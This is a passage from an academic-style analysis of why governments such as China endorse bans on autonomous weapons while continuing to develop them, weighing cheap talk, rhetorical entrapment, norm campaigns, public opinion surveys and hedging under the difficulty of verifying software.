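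Another comparison is the treaty against placing weapons in orbit that China and Russia proposed in 2008, a year after China had destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile. The proposal did not ban such missiles, and American officials objected that it had no means of verification. It is still useful to its sponsors because the treaty's opponents have to vote against a text about keeping weapons out of space. In December 2025, according to the United Nations, the General Assembly voted 123 to 52 for a resolution that urged work on the updated draft.

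But Kania also cites research by the political scientist Iain Johnston, who found that China after Mao sometimes accepted arms control commitments that constrained it. Military writing about legal warfare shows only how some officers think about law, and the foreign ministry may have had other reasons for endorsing the ban.

### Whether support fades as a ban gets closer

If an endorsement is cheap talk, a state building the capability should withdraw it as the ban becomes more likely to be adopted. China's record seems to fit. It called for a rule in 2016 and 2018, when the talks were far from producing one. By 2025, a draft existed and dozens of states were ready to negotiate, but China was asking only for further discussions.

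However, adoption may not have become more likely. Support for negotiations grew, but adopting a text by consensus still required the agreement of Russia and the United States, and both opposed one. China's enthusiasm may have faded for another reason, such as progress in its own programmes.

China's choice of forum is a better clue to its sincerity. It prefers the CCW, where any party can block a treaty, and has abstained in the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. A government that endorsed a ban without wanting one would prefer a forum where the ban could be blocked. But China might also prefer the CCW if it sincerely wanted a ban, because a treaty made without the United States and Russia would bind China but not its rivals.

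Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a report in The Guardian, lists China and Iran among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol at the November 2026 Review Conference. If that is right, China's support recovered just as the parties were deciding whether to negotiate, which would complicate the cheap-talk explanation. But Russia had been obstructing the conference since its first day, so the talks were unlikely to succeed, and a state that did not want a ban could have expressed the same support.

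Iran had abstained in 2024 and 2025. It had a reason to want rules for other countries, since the United States had used AI-enabled targeting in its strikes on Iran. Its apparent change of position could reflect that experience, and so could be sincere even though a Russian veto meant Iran had little to lose by it.

Britain, France and South Korea fit the prediction more closely. All three voted for the 2024 resolution, and none voted against the October 2026 text that called for negotiations on an instrument. At the conference three weeks later, according to Bot Mutiny, they were among the countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. The three had never endorsed a ban, so this is weaker evidence than a withdrawn endorsement would be. It shows that support for a process can shrink when the process might produce obligations.

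A treaty process outside the CCW, without a veto, would test China's endorsement much better, because a ban would be far more likely to be adopted and China would have to decide whether to take part. If China stayed out, though, it would again be unclear whether its endorsement was cheap talk or whether it was worried about its rivals, unless the United States and Russia had joined.

### How an insincere endorsement can bind later

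Critics of the cheap talk explanation can reply that words have consequences their speakers don't intend. In *The Community Trap* (2001), the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig asked why the European Union admitted poorer countries from central and eastern Europe when several members expected to lose from it. Those members had said for decades that the community was open to all European democracies. When the applicants and their supporters quoted this back, the reluctant governments could not openly refuse without looking hypocritical, and eventually gave way. Schimmelfennig called this rhetorical entrapment.

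It can happen to autocracies too. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 mainly to get other countries to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in return it endorsed a passage on human rights. The passage was not legally binding and no Soviet court would enforce it. But within two years dissidents in Moscow and Prague were citing it against their governments, and Western diplomats raised their cases at follow-up meetings. The authorities imprisoned many of the dissidents. Historians still disagree about how much the Final Act contributed to the collapse of communist rule.

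In the illustration, entrapment is a penalty for backing out. Suppose the builder endorses when q is 0.05, and q later rises to 0.3. Standing by the endorsement then carries an expected loss of 3, so the builder will back out unless it would lose more than that from the embarrassment. A builder that foresees this will hesitate to endorse, and its endorsement, if it still gives one, will be more informative. Entrapment therefore works best on governments that don't expect anyone to remember their endorsements.

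Conditions are less favourable for autonomous weapons than they were in the European Union, whose members met constantly and cared about their standing with one another. Critics also need a clear promise to quote. China worded its position so narrowly that it can answer most accusations, and it drew little visible criticism when it left the ban out of its 2025 paper. Campaigners can still cite its 2018 statement, and they could make more use of it if China ever fielded a weapon close to its own definition.

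### Whether signing changes what states do

Most states keep most of the treaties they join, but this may not mean that reluctant promises affect their behavior, because states choose which treaties to join. If the states that join a treaty would have complied anyway, even a perfect record of compliance would not show that the treaty had changed anything. Researchers call this the selection problem.

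George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that many agreements have good compliance and little enforcement because they are shallow. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. As agreements get deeper, states have more to gain by cheating, so enforcement has to become stronger. A ban on a weapon that no member planned to use would have almost no depth by this measure.

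The best-known attempt to measure the effect is Beth Simmons's 2000 paper *International Law and State Behavior*. She studied governments that accepted Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, which commits them not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions. She found that they were less likely to impose restrictions afterwards than comparable governments that had not accepted it.

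Jana von Stein reanalysed the case in 2005, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* The Fund had encouraged governments to accept the article once they had removed their restrictions and seemed able to manage without them. When she corrected for reasons to join that researchers can't directly observe, she found that the commitment itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that a treaty can both select its members and constrain them. They disputed her statistical method and still found an effect after matching similar countries.

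Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars usually treat commitment and signalling as alternative mechanisms. The difference matters for bans because an endorsement that reveals a state's intentions perfectly may do nothing to limit the weapon. When q is between 0.1 and 0.5 in the illustration, only restrained states endorse. Their endorsements are honest and their later compliance would be excellent, but all the builders stay outside the ban. To show that a ban constrains states, researchers would need to find a builder that joined and then stopped doing something it would otherwise have done.

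Simmons later found such changes in human rights, though not everywhere. *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) reports that treaties had their largest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, where citizens had both a reason to invoke the treaty and some chance of succeeding. People whom a government has imprisoned or discriminated against can invoke a human rights treaty in court. Few citizens can challenge a secret weapons programme this way, so pressure to keep a promise about weapons has to come mostly from other governments and organised campaigns.

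## Norm entrepreneurship: how campaigners and other states move the states that build

Campaigners and other governments may lead a state to endorse a ban in the first place, as well as hold it to that endorsement afterwards. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, provide the standard account of how this happens. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and they look for evidence of norms in how governments justify their actions. In the 1990s, for example, the United States kept explaining why it still needed landmines in South Korea, which it would have had no reason to do without a norm against mines.

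### How a norm spreads

In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a norm develops in three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. During emergence, a few committed people try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, saw the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. Finnemore and Sikkink think such people are hard to explain without empathy, altruism or belief in the cause. Campaigners need an organisation to work from, and because they can rarely coerce a powerful state, they have to persuade it. Few governments change their position at this stage without a strong movement at home.

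A cascade begins once enough states have adopted the norm. Other governments then follow even if nobody at home is asking them to, because the adopters praise states that join and criticise those that don't. Governments want their citizens to see that other countries approve of them, they want to belong to the group, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. Women's suffrage spread this way. It took more than eighty years, until 1930, for twenty states to adopt it, but another forty-eight did so in the next twenty years.

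Once a norm is internalised, people follow it from habit and hardly discuss it. Professional training helps people internalise norms, as when armies teach recruits the laws of war.

Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it. About sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Which states adopt the norm also matters, because some are critical, meaning the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. Britain and France were critical to the mine ban because they produced mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. The threshold is only a pattern in past cases, and Finnemore and Sikkink say nobody had explained why norms tip where they do.

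By this count, a norm tips once about 65 states, a third of the UN's members, adopt it. Twice as many favoured a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by September 2026, but favouring an instrument is not the same as adopting a rule, and most of the critical states, those that build the weapons, are not among the supporters.

A norm against deploying an AI capability might spread even without the great powers' support. The United States, Russia and China opposed the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and the political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that new norms can spread because great powers oppose them. One possible reason is that supporters who stop waiting for the great powers can write a stricter treaty, though an AI treaty written this way would still not bind the states doing most of the building.

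### How a weapon comes to seem unacceptable

Governments sometimes refrain from using a weapon that would help them. Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* examines this restraint for chemical and nuclear weapons. Governments held back even when their enemies could not retaliate in kind, so deterrence, the usual explanation, does not explain every case. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, although it had far more of them than anyone else and worried that its conventional forces were too weak.

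Price and Tannenwald attribute part of this restraint to taboos, which are strong norms against using a particular weapon. The harm a weapon does is not enough alone to make it taboo. The firebombing of Tokyo caused more destruction than the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima, yet incendiary bombs did not acquire the same stigma. Most Americans supported the atomic bombings at the time, and the stigma developed after the much larger thermonuclear weapons appeared. It then spread to small nuclear weapons, including ones that might have been useful on a battlefield.

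People have to build taboos, and they usually build them from older ones. Gas was easier to condemn because governments had already outlawed poison. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald traces the nuclear taboo partly to a worldwide grassroots movement and partly to Cold War power politics.

Leaders can also become willing to break a taboo they otherwise accept when it conflicts with another moral duty. Dolan (2013) makes this argument in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, which examines General George Marshall's 1945 proposal to use chemical weapons against Japanese forces. A commander who believes that an autonomous weapon would save soldiers' lives could face a similar conflict.

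### Governments with more than one audience

Within a government, the decisions to endorse a ban and to keep building often come from different people. Diplomats at the Geneva talks meet the same foreign colleagues year after year and have to defend their country's position in front of them. An air force answers to its own commanders and compares itself with rival air forces. Both can do their jobs well, so a combination that looks calculated may be one that nobody planned.

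In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described negotiations as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with both foreign governments and domestic groups. He called the set of agreements that the domestic groups would accept the win-set. A deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

Suppose that the foreign ministry and the defence ministry must both approve a government's position on autonomous weapons. The foreign ministry won't accept outright opposition to a ban, because that would be embarrassing abroad. The defence ministry won't accept a full ban, because that would stop its programmes. The only position left is a ban on use alone. The government endorses it and keeps building, although neither ministry set out to do both.

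Putnam also explained how foreign pressure can change the outcome of a domestic policy argument. At the Bonn economic summit in 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise. Some people in each government already wanted the policy but had been losing the argument at home, and foreign demands helped them win. If this applies to weapons, campaigners should have most success where some officials already agree with them.

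The French government may be divided over autonomous weapons. In 2018 President Emmanuel Macron told Wired that he was "dead against" them and that a human should decide whether to attack. That year his diplomats rejected new international law on such weapons, and the army later planned a unit of combat robots. But combat robots do not necessarily choose their own targets, so the French position could also be consistent.

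Within a military, the officials who buy autonomous weapons and the soldiers who would fight beside them may want different things. Carpenter (2013), in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, found that American military personnel, veterans and their families opposed these weapons more strongly than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed.

### China and the fear of standing alone

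Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2008) is the most detailed study of how diplomatic pressure has affected China. Johnston interviewed Chinese officials and compared China's arms control decisions in the 1980s and 1990s with those its military interests would predict. He focused on what he called social influence, in which a state changes its behaviour to win approval or avoid disapproval, without necessarily changing its mind.

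The main case is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in September 1996. China had conducted 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, so a ban would preserve a large American lead in experience. China had wanted an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those for engineering projects, but hardly any other country supported this, and China dropped the demand in June 1996. Johnston found that Chinese officials worried about being blamed for the treaty's failure and about standing apart from a large majority. Nobody had offered China a comparable military benefit or threatened it with serious sanctions.

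China may have had motives other than social pressure for signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also restricted the United States and Russia and would have made it harder for India to develop its arsenal. China carried out its last tests just before signing and has never ratified the treaty, although it has not announced a test since. But the treaty restricted building as well as use, because a state that can't test has more difficulty designing new warheads. China's signature is therefore stronger evidence of social pressure than its endorsement of a ban on autonomous weapons, which did not require it to stop anything.

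Johnston's findings also suggest that pressure on China should work best when China would be nearly alone in refusing, in a forum it has already joined and values. China accepted tighter rules on mines within the CCW in 1996, but stayed out of the full ban that other states negotiated elsewhere the following year. In the talks on autonomous weapons, the United States and Russia have refused more openly than China, so China has had little reason to fear isolation.

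### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London in April 2013 and had grown to 160 organisations in 66 countries by 2020. Several of its leaders had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and they used many of the same methods, including briefing diplomats, publishing lists of supportive states and recruiting prominent scientists.

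The campaign waited much longer than its predecessors before turning to other forums. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots' Has Just Been Cleared* notes that opponents of landmines left the CCW after one failed review conference. Opponents of autonomous weapons stayed through two, partly because the pandemic disrupted the talks. The November 2026 conference was the third since the talks began.

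One of the campaign's main early arguments was that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that this implies the weapons would become acceptable if machines learned to tell them apart. They would rather put human dignity first, arguing that a machine that decides to kill someone treats that person as an object, however accurate it is.

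The two political scientists have also compared the campaign with the one against blinding lasers, which China proposed as a model in 2016. They found several differences:

- A blinding laser is a recognisable kind of weapon, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon.
- Blindness is a specific injury that people can easily imagine. An autonomous weapon may wound its victims in the same way as any other gun or bomb.
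- Opponents of lasers could appeal to an established rule against causing soldiers unnecessary suffering. No equally settled rule requires human control over weapons.

The name "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the problem sound like science fiction, which helps governments that call a treaty premature. Rosert and Sauer therefore recommended a general duty to keep weapons under human control rather than a ban on a category of weapon. The campaign had already begun to move that way by 2019. Builders would find it harder to avoid such a duty through a narrow definition, because it would apply to every weapon that can select and attack targets. But they might find it easier to accept in principle, since governments could go on arguing about how much control is enough.

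### How firmly the public objects

Campaigners cite opinion polls partly because the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience", and some lawyers argue that a weapon most people find abhorrent violates it. Polls can also influence politicians directly. In 2022, Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia reported an experiment in which showing polling data to British members of parliament changed their views on a foreign policy question.

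In most countries surveyed, more people oppose autonomous weapons than support them. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a late-2018 survey of 18,795 people. The table gives the results for six of the countries.

| Country | Support use in war | Oppose use in war |
|---|---|---|
| India | 50% | 37% |
| Israel | 41% | 41% |
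| Brazil | 36% | 46% |
| China | 32% | 60% |
| United States | 24% | 52% |
| Great Britain | 21% | 54% |
| All 26 countries | 22% | 61% |

A second poll, in December 2020, produced almost the same totals. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021), 62% of respondents in 28 countries were opposed and 21% were in favour. These opinions don't predict government policy very well. Brazil has led the push for negotiations and the US government has helped to block them, yet the Brazilian public was less opposed than the American public.

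Survey experiments suggest that many people's objections to autonomous weapons depend on the circumstances. In two studies of Americans for *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question so that he could attribute any difference in their answers to the wording. Respondents were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops.

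In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Charli Carpenter objected to Horowitz's interpretation of his results. Her own 2013 survey had found that about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Carpenter and Horowitz disagree partly about what the Martens Clause means. A person can think a weapon is wrong and still want it after learning that an enemy has it, so Horowitz's results may show how much pressure a moral belief can withstand without showing that the belief is absent. But governments usually have news about a rival when they decide whether to build a weapon.

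*Algorithmic Aversion* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2024) tested objections to autonomous weapons on 999 Americans. Participants read about a commander in a UN-mandated operation who had to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. Most preferred the remote-controlled drone when the autonomous one had no advantage. But when the autonomous drone was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target, support shifted substantially towards it. Telling people that a military officer would take responsibility had no clear effect, and the researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition.

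This is a problem for the campaign because better technology could reduce the risk of error, which seems to influence the public most. Technology can't remove the objection based on dignity, but that objection seems to influence people less. *Morally opposed* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) is somewhat more encouraging for campaigners. In its two large American surveys, moral conviction about these weapons was common, although some people's views depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

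*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports similar results from an experiment in Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* reports that information about targeting errors affected people similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This doesn't contradict Horowitz, who varied whether others were developing the weapons and whether the weapons would protect troops. Chinese respondents were more supportive than those in the other three countries, so unusually strong opposition at home probably doesn't explain why the Chinese government endorses a ban.

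*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey, which was not an experiment. It asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, to rate six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale, ranging from analysing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The last was the least popular in every country, but respondents did not reject military AI in general. Support for the six uses together depended most on whether people thought AI benefits society, and next on how willing they were to use military force. Moral opposition to machines that kill mattered mainly for the fully autonomous system.

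Public opinion therefore puts more pressure on governments to reject one kind of use than to stop building military AI. A government could satisfy most of these respondents by promising that a human will approve each attack, while developing everything else.

### What norm entrepreneurship predicts

If campaigners and other states lead governments to endorse bans, the endorsements should come after campaigns, and governments should sometimes make sacrifices that bring no strategic benefit. The bans should also widen as the norm becomes stronger, for example from covering only the use of a weapon to covering its production too.

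China first proposed a protocol on autonomous weapons in 2016, three years after the campaign against them began. That timing is consistent with campaigners having influenced China, but it is weak evidence, because few people were asking governments for a position before the campaign. A better test would compare governments that campaigners lobbied heavily with similar governments they mostly ignored.

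There is less evidence that the campaign has led states to make sacrifices. None of the ten builders described earlier has publicly given up a programme in response to it. China's signature on the test ban shows that social pressure can lead a state to make a more demanding commitment, but that pressure came from a large majority of states when a treaty was nearly complete.

Restrictions on the states that build these capabilities have not widened either. China's language became vaguer between 2018 and 2025, even as the General Assembly's resolutions became more demanding. The nuclear taboo is also a reason not to assume that a norm against use will eventually extend to production. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads while the taboo was growing, and the nuclear powers still have about twelve thousand.

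### Whether states ban only useless weapons

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and security, have a simpler theory. They expect states to ban weapons that have little military value and keep the rest. On this view, campaigners get the credit for bans that barely weaken the armed forces, and no campaign will get a useful weapon banned.

Price and Tannenwald are constructivists, who think shared ideas help determine what states want. They reply that armed forces have often judged chemical weapons useful, so uselessness can't explain the taboo. They also argue that usefulness partly depends on the norm. An army that expects never to use gas doesn't train with it or plan around it, so the gas is less useful when war comes. A realist who points to the army's lack of interest may be mistaking a result of the taboo for its cause.

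Herzog (2026), in *Too Brutal for War*, found that Americans judge weapons in a way that fits the constructivist view. The experiment varied expected civilian casualties, effectiveness and weapon type across a series of military strikes. Casualties mattered most, but people still preferred some weapons to others when casualties and effectiveness were the same. They ranked conventional strikes above cluster munitions, and put chemical, biological and nuclear weapons last. The public doesn't choose what an army buys, so this is only indirect evidence about governments.

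The landmine ban can be cited as evidence both that norms restrain states and that military need matters more. Armies regarded mines as useful before the campaign, and many gave them up anyway. But campaigners combined moral arguments with research that questioned the military value of mines. After following the norm for years, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they wanted the option of using mines against a Russian invasion.

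Autonomous weapons are a harder case for campaigners than mines were, because their military value is increasing. Drones that can find a target after losing contact with their operator are already useful in Ukraine, where jamming is common. Realists would expect governments to ban only the versions that commanders don't want, such as weapons that nobody can recall, and China's 2018 definition is close to that. The constructivist explanation would be much stronger if a government gave up an autonomous weapon that its armed forces wanted to keep.

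## Hedging: keeping a weapon because a rival's cannot be checked

A government that hedges wants the ban to succeed but keeps the weapon in case a rival breaks it. Whether that makes sense depends on how likely a breach is and how badly it would hurt an unprepared state.

### An illustration

Suppose, again using invented numbers, that building a weapon costs a state 1 unit. If a rival uses the weapon, a state that hasn't built it loses 20 units, but one that has loses only 5 because it can defend itself or reply in kind. If p is the chance that the rival uses the weapon, the expected loss is 1 + 5p for a state that builds and 20p for a state that doesn't. Building has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 1/15, or about 0.067.

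| Situation | Chance of use (p) | Cost if the state builds | Cost if it doesn't | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0.3 | 2.5 | 6.0 | Build |
| Use ban without verification | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | Build |
| Verified ban | 0.03 | 1.15 | 0.6 | Disarm |

The use ban lowers the state's expected loss by 0.5, so the state has a sincere reason to endorse it. But if the state also stopped building, its expected loss would double from 2 to 4. Its best choice is to endorse the ban and keep building, even if it would never use the weapon first.

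A state that was 90% sure of its rival's restraint would still build the weapon, because being unprepared is so dangerous. Campaigners could therefore strengthen a norm enough to make war much less terrible without persuading any government to close a programme.

A verified ban would reduce the state's loss by another 1.4, from 2.0 to 0.6, so the state should accept inspections unless they would make it lose more than 1.4. The inspectors' salaries are a small expense, but the state could lose much more from what the inspectors learn.

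### When inspections are dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why states arm, because a state that was complying could prove it by letting its rival inspect it. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

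In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it and can respond by attacking or by building weapons of its own. For an agreement to work, the chance of detection must be high enough to deter cheating. The watching state also must not learn so much that it would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. No agreement is possible when any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much.

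Leaving aside the discount that the model applies to future gains, cheating doesn't pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the reward for compliance that the cheater would lose, G is the cheater's gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the expected punishment and the right side is the temptation.

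The value of λ depends largely on breakout time, the time a state needs to go from permitted activity to a usable forbidden capability. Suppose S is 3, G is 10 and k is 0.1. If λ is 0.1, the watching state needs at least a 22% chance of detecting the work in each period. If breakout becomes faster and λ doubles to 0.2, it needs at least a 54% chance.

In the model, the two states could always reach an agreement, however short the breakout time, if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying. This is because enough access would expose cheating immediately, and both states would save the cost of an arms race. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results hold when both sides can arm.

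They tested the theory on three periods, using government records and the work of historians. The first was the dispute over Iraq's weapons between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems, although Iraq did plan to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

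The second period was between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and the treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories, however, could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Inspectors had managed to monitor Germany's forces after the First World War, but Britain didn't want them examining its own. It feared that they would reveal what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then doubt British promises of protection.

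The Cold War provides the best example of states disarming once they could check each other. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections either. Negotiators later designed narrower checks, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of others. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device, which used neutron readings to tell apart two missiles that looked identical from the outside. The 1987 treaty eliminated the whole class of missiles on both sides.

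These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman selected them, and other things changed too. For example, Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because they had decided that their generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence more than military secrets. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important but doesn't show that the trade-off caused all of that spending.

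### Why treaties seldom reach development

Some weapons are much harder to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains this through two features of dual-use technology: how easily an observer can distinguish its military and civilian versions, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the versions look alike, and that access exposes more military and commercial secrets when the technology is widely used.

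To test this, they listed 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with in the modern era. Some changed enough over time to count more than once, which gave 29 cases. They rated each case on both features and compared the ratings with the agreements states had reached or failed to reach.

| Military and civilian versions | Use | Cases | Examples | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Both cases |
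| Easy to tell apart | Widespread | 16 | Warships, tanks, artillery | Many, with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some, often with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Widespread | 5 | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953 | One, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems |

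Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". It includes space technology since 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that it was civilian but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites.

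The pattern is clear, but the dead zone contains only five cases, and the researchers rated each one by judgment. The missile agreements of the 1970s also have more than one possible explanation. Coe and Vaynman attribute them to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped, but put more weight on a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space missions, but by 1971 American intelligence could easily tell the two programmes apart.

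For weapons that resemble civilian technology, a ban on use may be the most that states can check. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the 1925 Geneva Protocol covered only battlefield use, the most observable activity. A government might choose such a ban because it distrusts its rivals rather than to protect its own programme. But states sometimes agree to rules they can't check, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans development without any system of inspections.

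### Software that changes after the inspectors leave

AI combines the two features that make agreements hardest. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any evidence of their purpose hidden in the code. Armies and companies are also likely to use AI for so many tasks that access to one system could reveal weaknesses in others. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control the technology itself face "insurmountable challenges".

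Even complete access might not help for long. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) note that a state could pass an inspection and then update its software, which is much faster than building missiles or nuclear plants. Breakout time could fall from years to minutes. Because software is easy to copy, it's also hard to prove that no copy remains. Coe and Vaynman's optimistic result assumes that a state can make its compliance visible if it wants to, but even a compliant state may be unable to do that with software.

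The same drone can often be set either to act autonomously or to wait for an operator's approval, so inspectors would have to read its control software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject such inspections as far too intrusive.

Inspectors have similar difficulty with AI that isn't part of a weapon. A nuclear inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), an inspector at a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from forbidden computations. Researchers have proposed other ways to monitor AI training, mostly by tracking the chips.

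States could make a ban easier to check by making it broader. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. Inspectors can see a weapon mount more easily than an algorithm. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile rather than just the nuclear-armed ones. Altmann thinks banning all armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification, but that it is too late to do so because about 40 countries already have armed drones.

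Defence gives governments another reason to build autonomous weapons. A gas mask protects a soldier from chemical weapons without being one, but a defence against autonomous weapons may have to be autonomous itself. Altmann says speed is probably the strongest military reason for autonomy, since a machine can react in a fraction of a second while a person may need minutes. If a hundred drones arrive together, operators may not have time to approve each shot. Some warships already carry guns, such as the American Phalanx, with an automatic mode for stopping incoming missiles, and Altmann would exempt these guns from a ban. The exemption is sensible, but it would let states keep developing software that finds and attacks targets. States would also need realistic attacking swarms to test their defences.

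A short breakout time could make hedging less provocative, because a government could field only drones that need an operator's approval, keep the autonomous software in reserve and install it if a rival broke the ban. But commanders would be reluctant to rely on software they had never tested, so the government would probably continue development and trials.

### What outsiders can see when a weapon is used

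States can usually observe the use of a weapon more easily than its development. A state develops weapons on its own territory, often in buildings also used for civilian work, but it uses them in front of an enemy who has every reason to collect evidence, and their use leaves wreckage, injuries and witnesses. For weapons that resemble civilian technology, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments may do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities, but other states can then respond only after the damage is done.

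Autonomous weapons weaken this advantage. Doctors can recognise gas injuries, but a drone strike looks much the same whether a person or a computer chose the target. The dispute over whether Turkish drones in Libya attacked without operators shows how hard it can be to tell, even when experts know which weapon was used.

Altmann describes a way to check attacks afterwards, which he and Mark Gubrud first proposed in 2013. Every attack by an uncrewed weapon would produce a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered, and the weapon would keep a second record of when it fired. The state would hold both records, but an international organisation would receive a hash of each, a short code that doesn't reveal the record's contents but would no longer match if anyone altered it. Months later, when the information no longer mattered to the fighting, the organisation could request the originals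 and compare them with the codes.

This scheme addresses the trade-off between transparency and security by delaying disclosure. The organisation could investigate attacks chosen at random or ones that look suspicious, such as an attack by a swarm that split into more groups than the available operators could have controlled. But someone still has to develop and test the system, and Altmann says researchers need to study how states might cheat. A government also can't use it to find out beforehand whether its rival has autonomous weapons ready. In the illustration, the scheme might reduce p by making violations easier to prove, but a hedger would keep building unless p fell below 0.067.

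### What hedging predicts

If governments endorse bans while hedging, we would expect them to try to keep a right to retaliate, as several major powers did when they joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Scharre and Lamberth argue that during a war, fear of reprisal restrains armies more than legal obligations do. They cite Hitler, who refrained from bombing British cities early in the Second World War because he expected Britain to respond in kind. A government that is hedging therefore has little use for a promise that still binds it after its enemy has broken the ban.

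A hedger's spending should also depend on its rival's, though this is hard to measure when budgets are secret and much of the work is civilian. Rising budgets on both sides are weak evidence of hedging, because a state seeking superiority would also spend more when its rival did. If the rival cut back, however, a hedger should make cuts too, while a state seeking superiority would try to move further ahead.

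Hedgers should also disarm when reliable verification becomes available on acceptable terms. The missile treaty of 1987 is a good example. But verification may not be enough to sustain an agreement. New START limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, and the two countries had decades of experience inspecting each other's missiles. Yet inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

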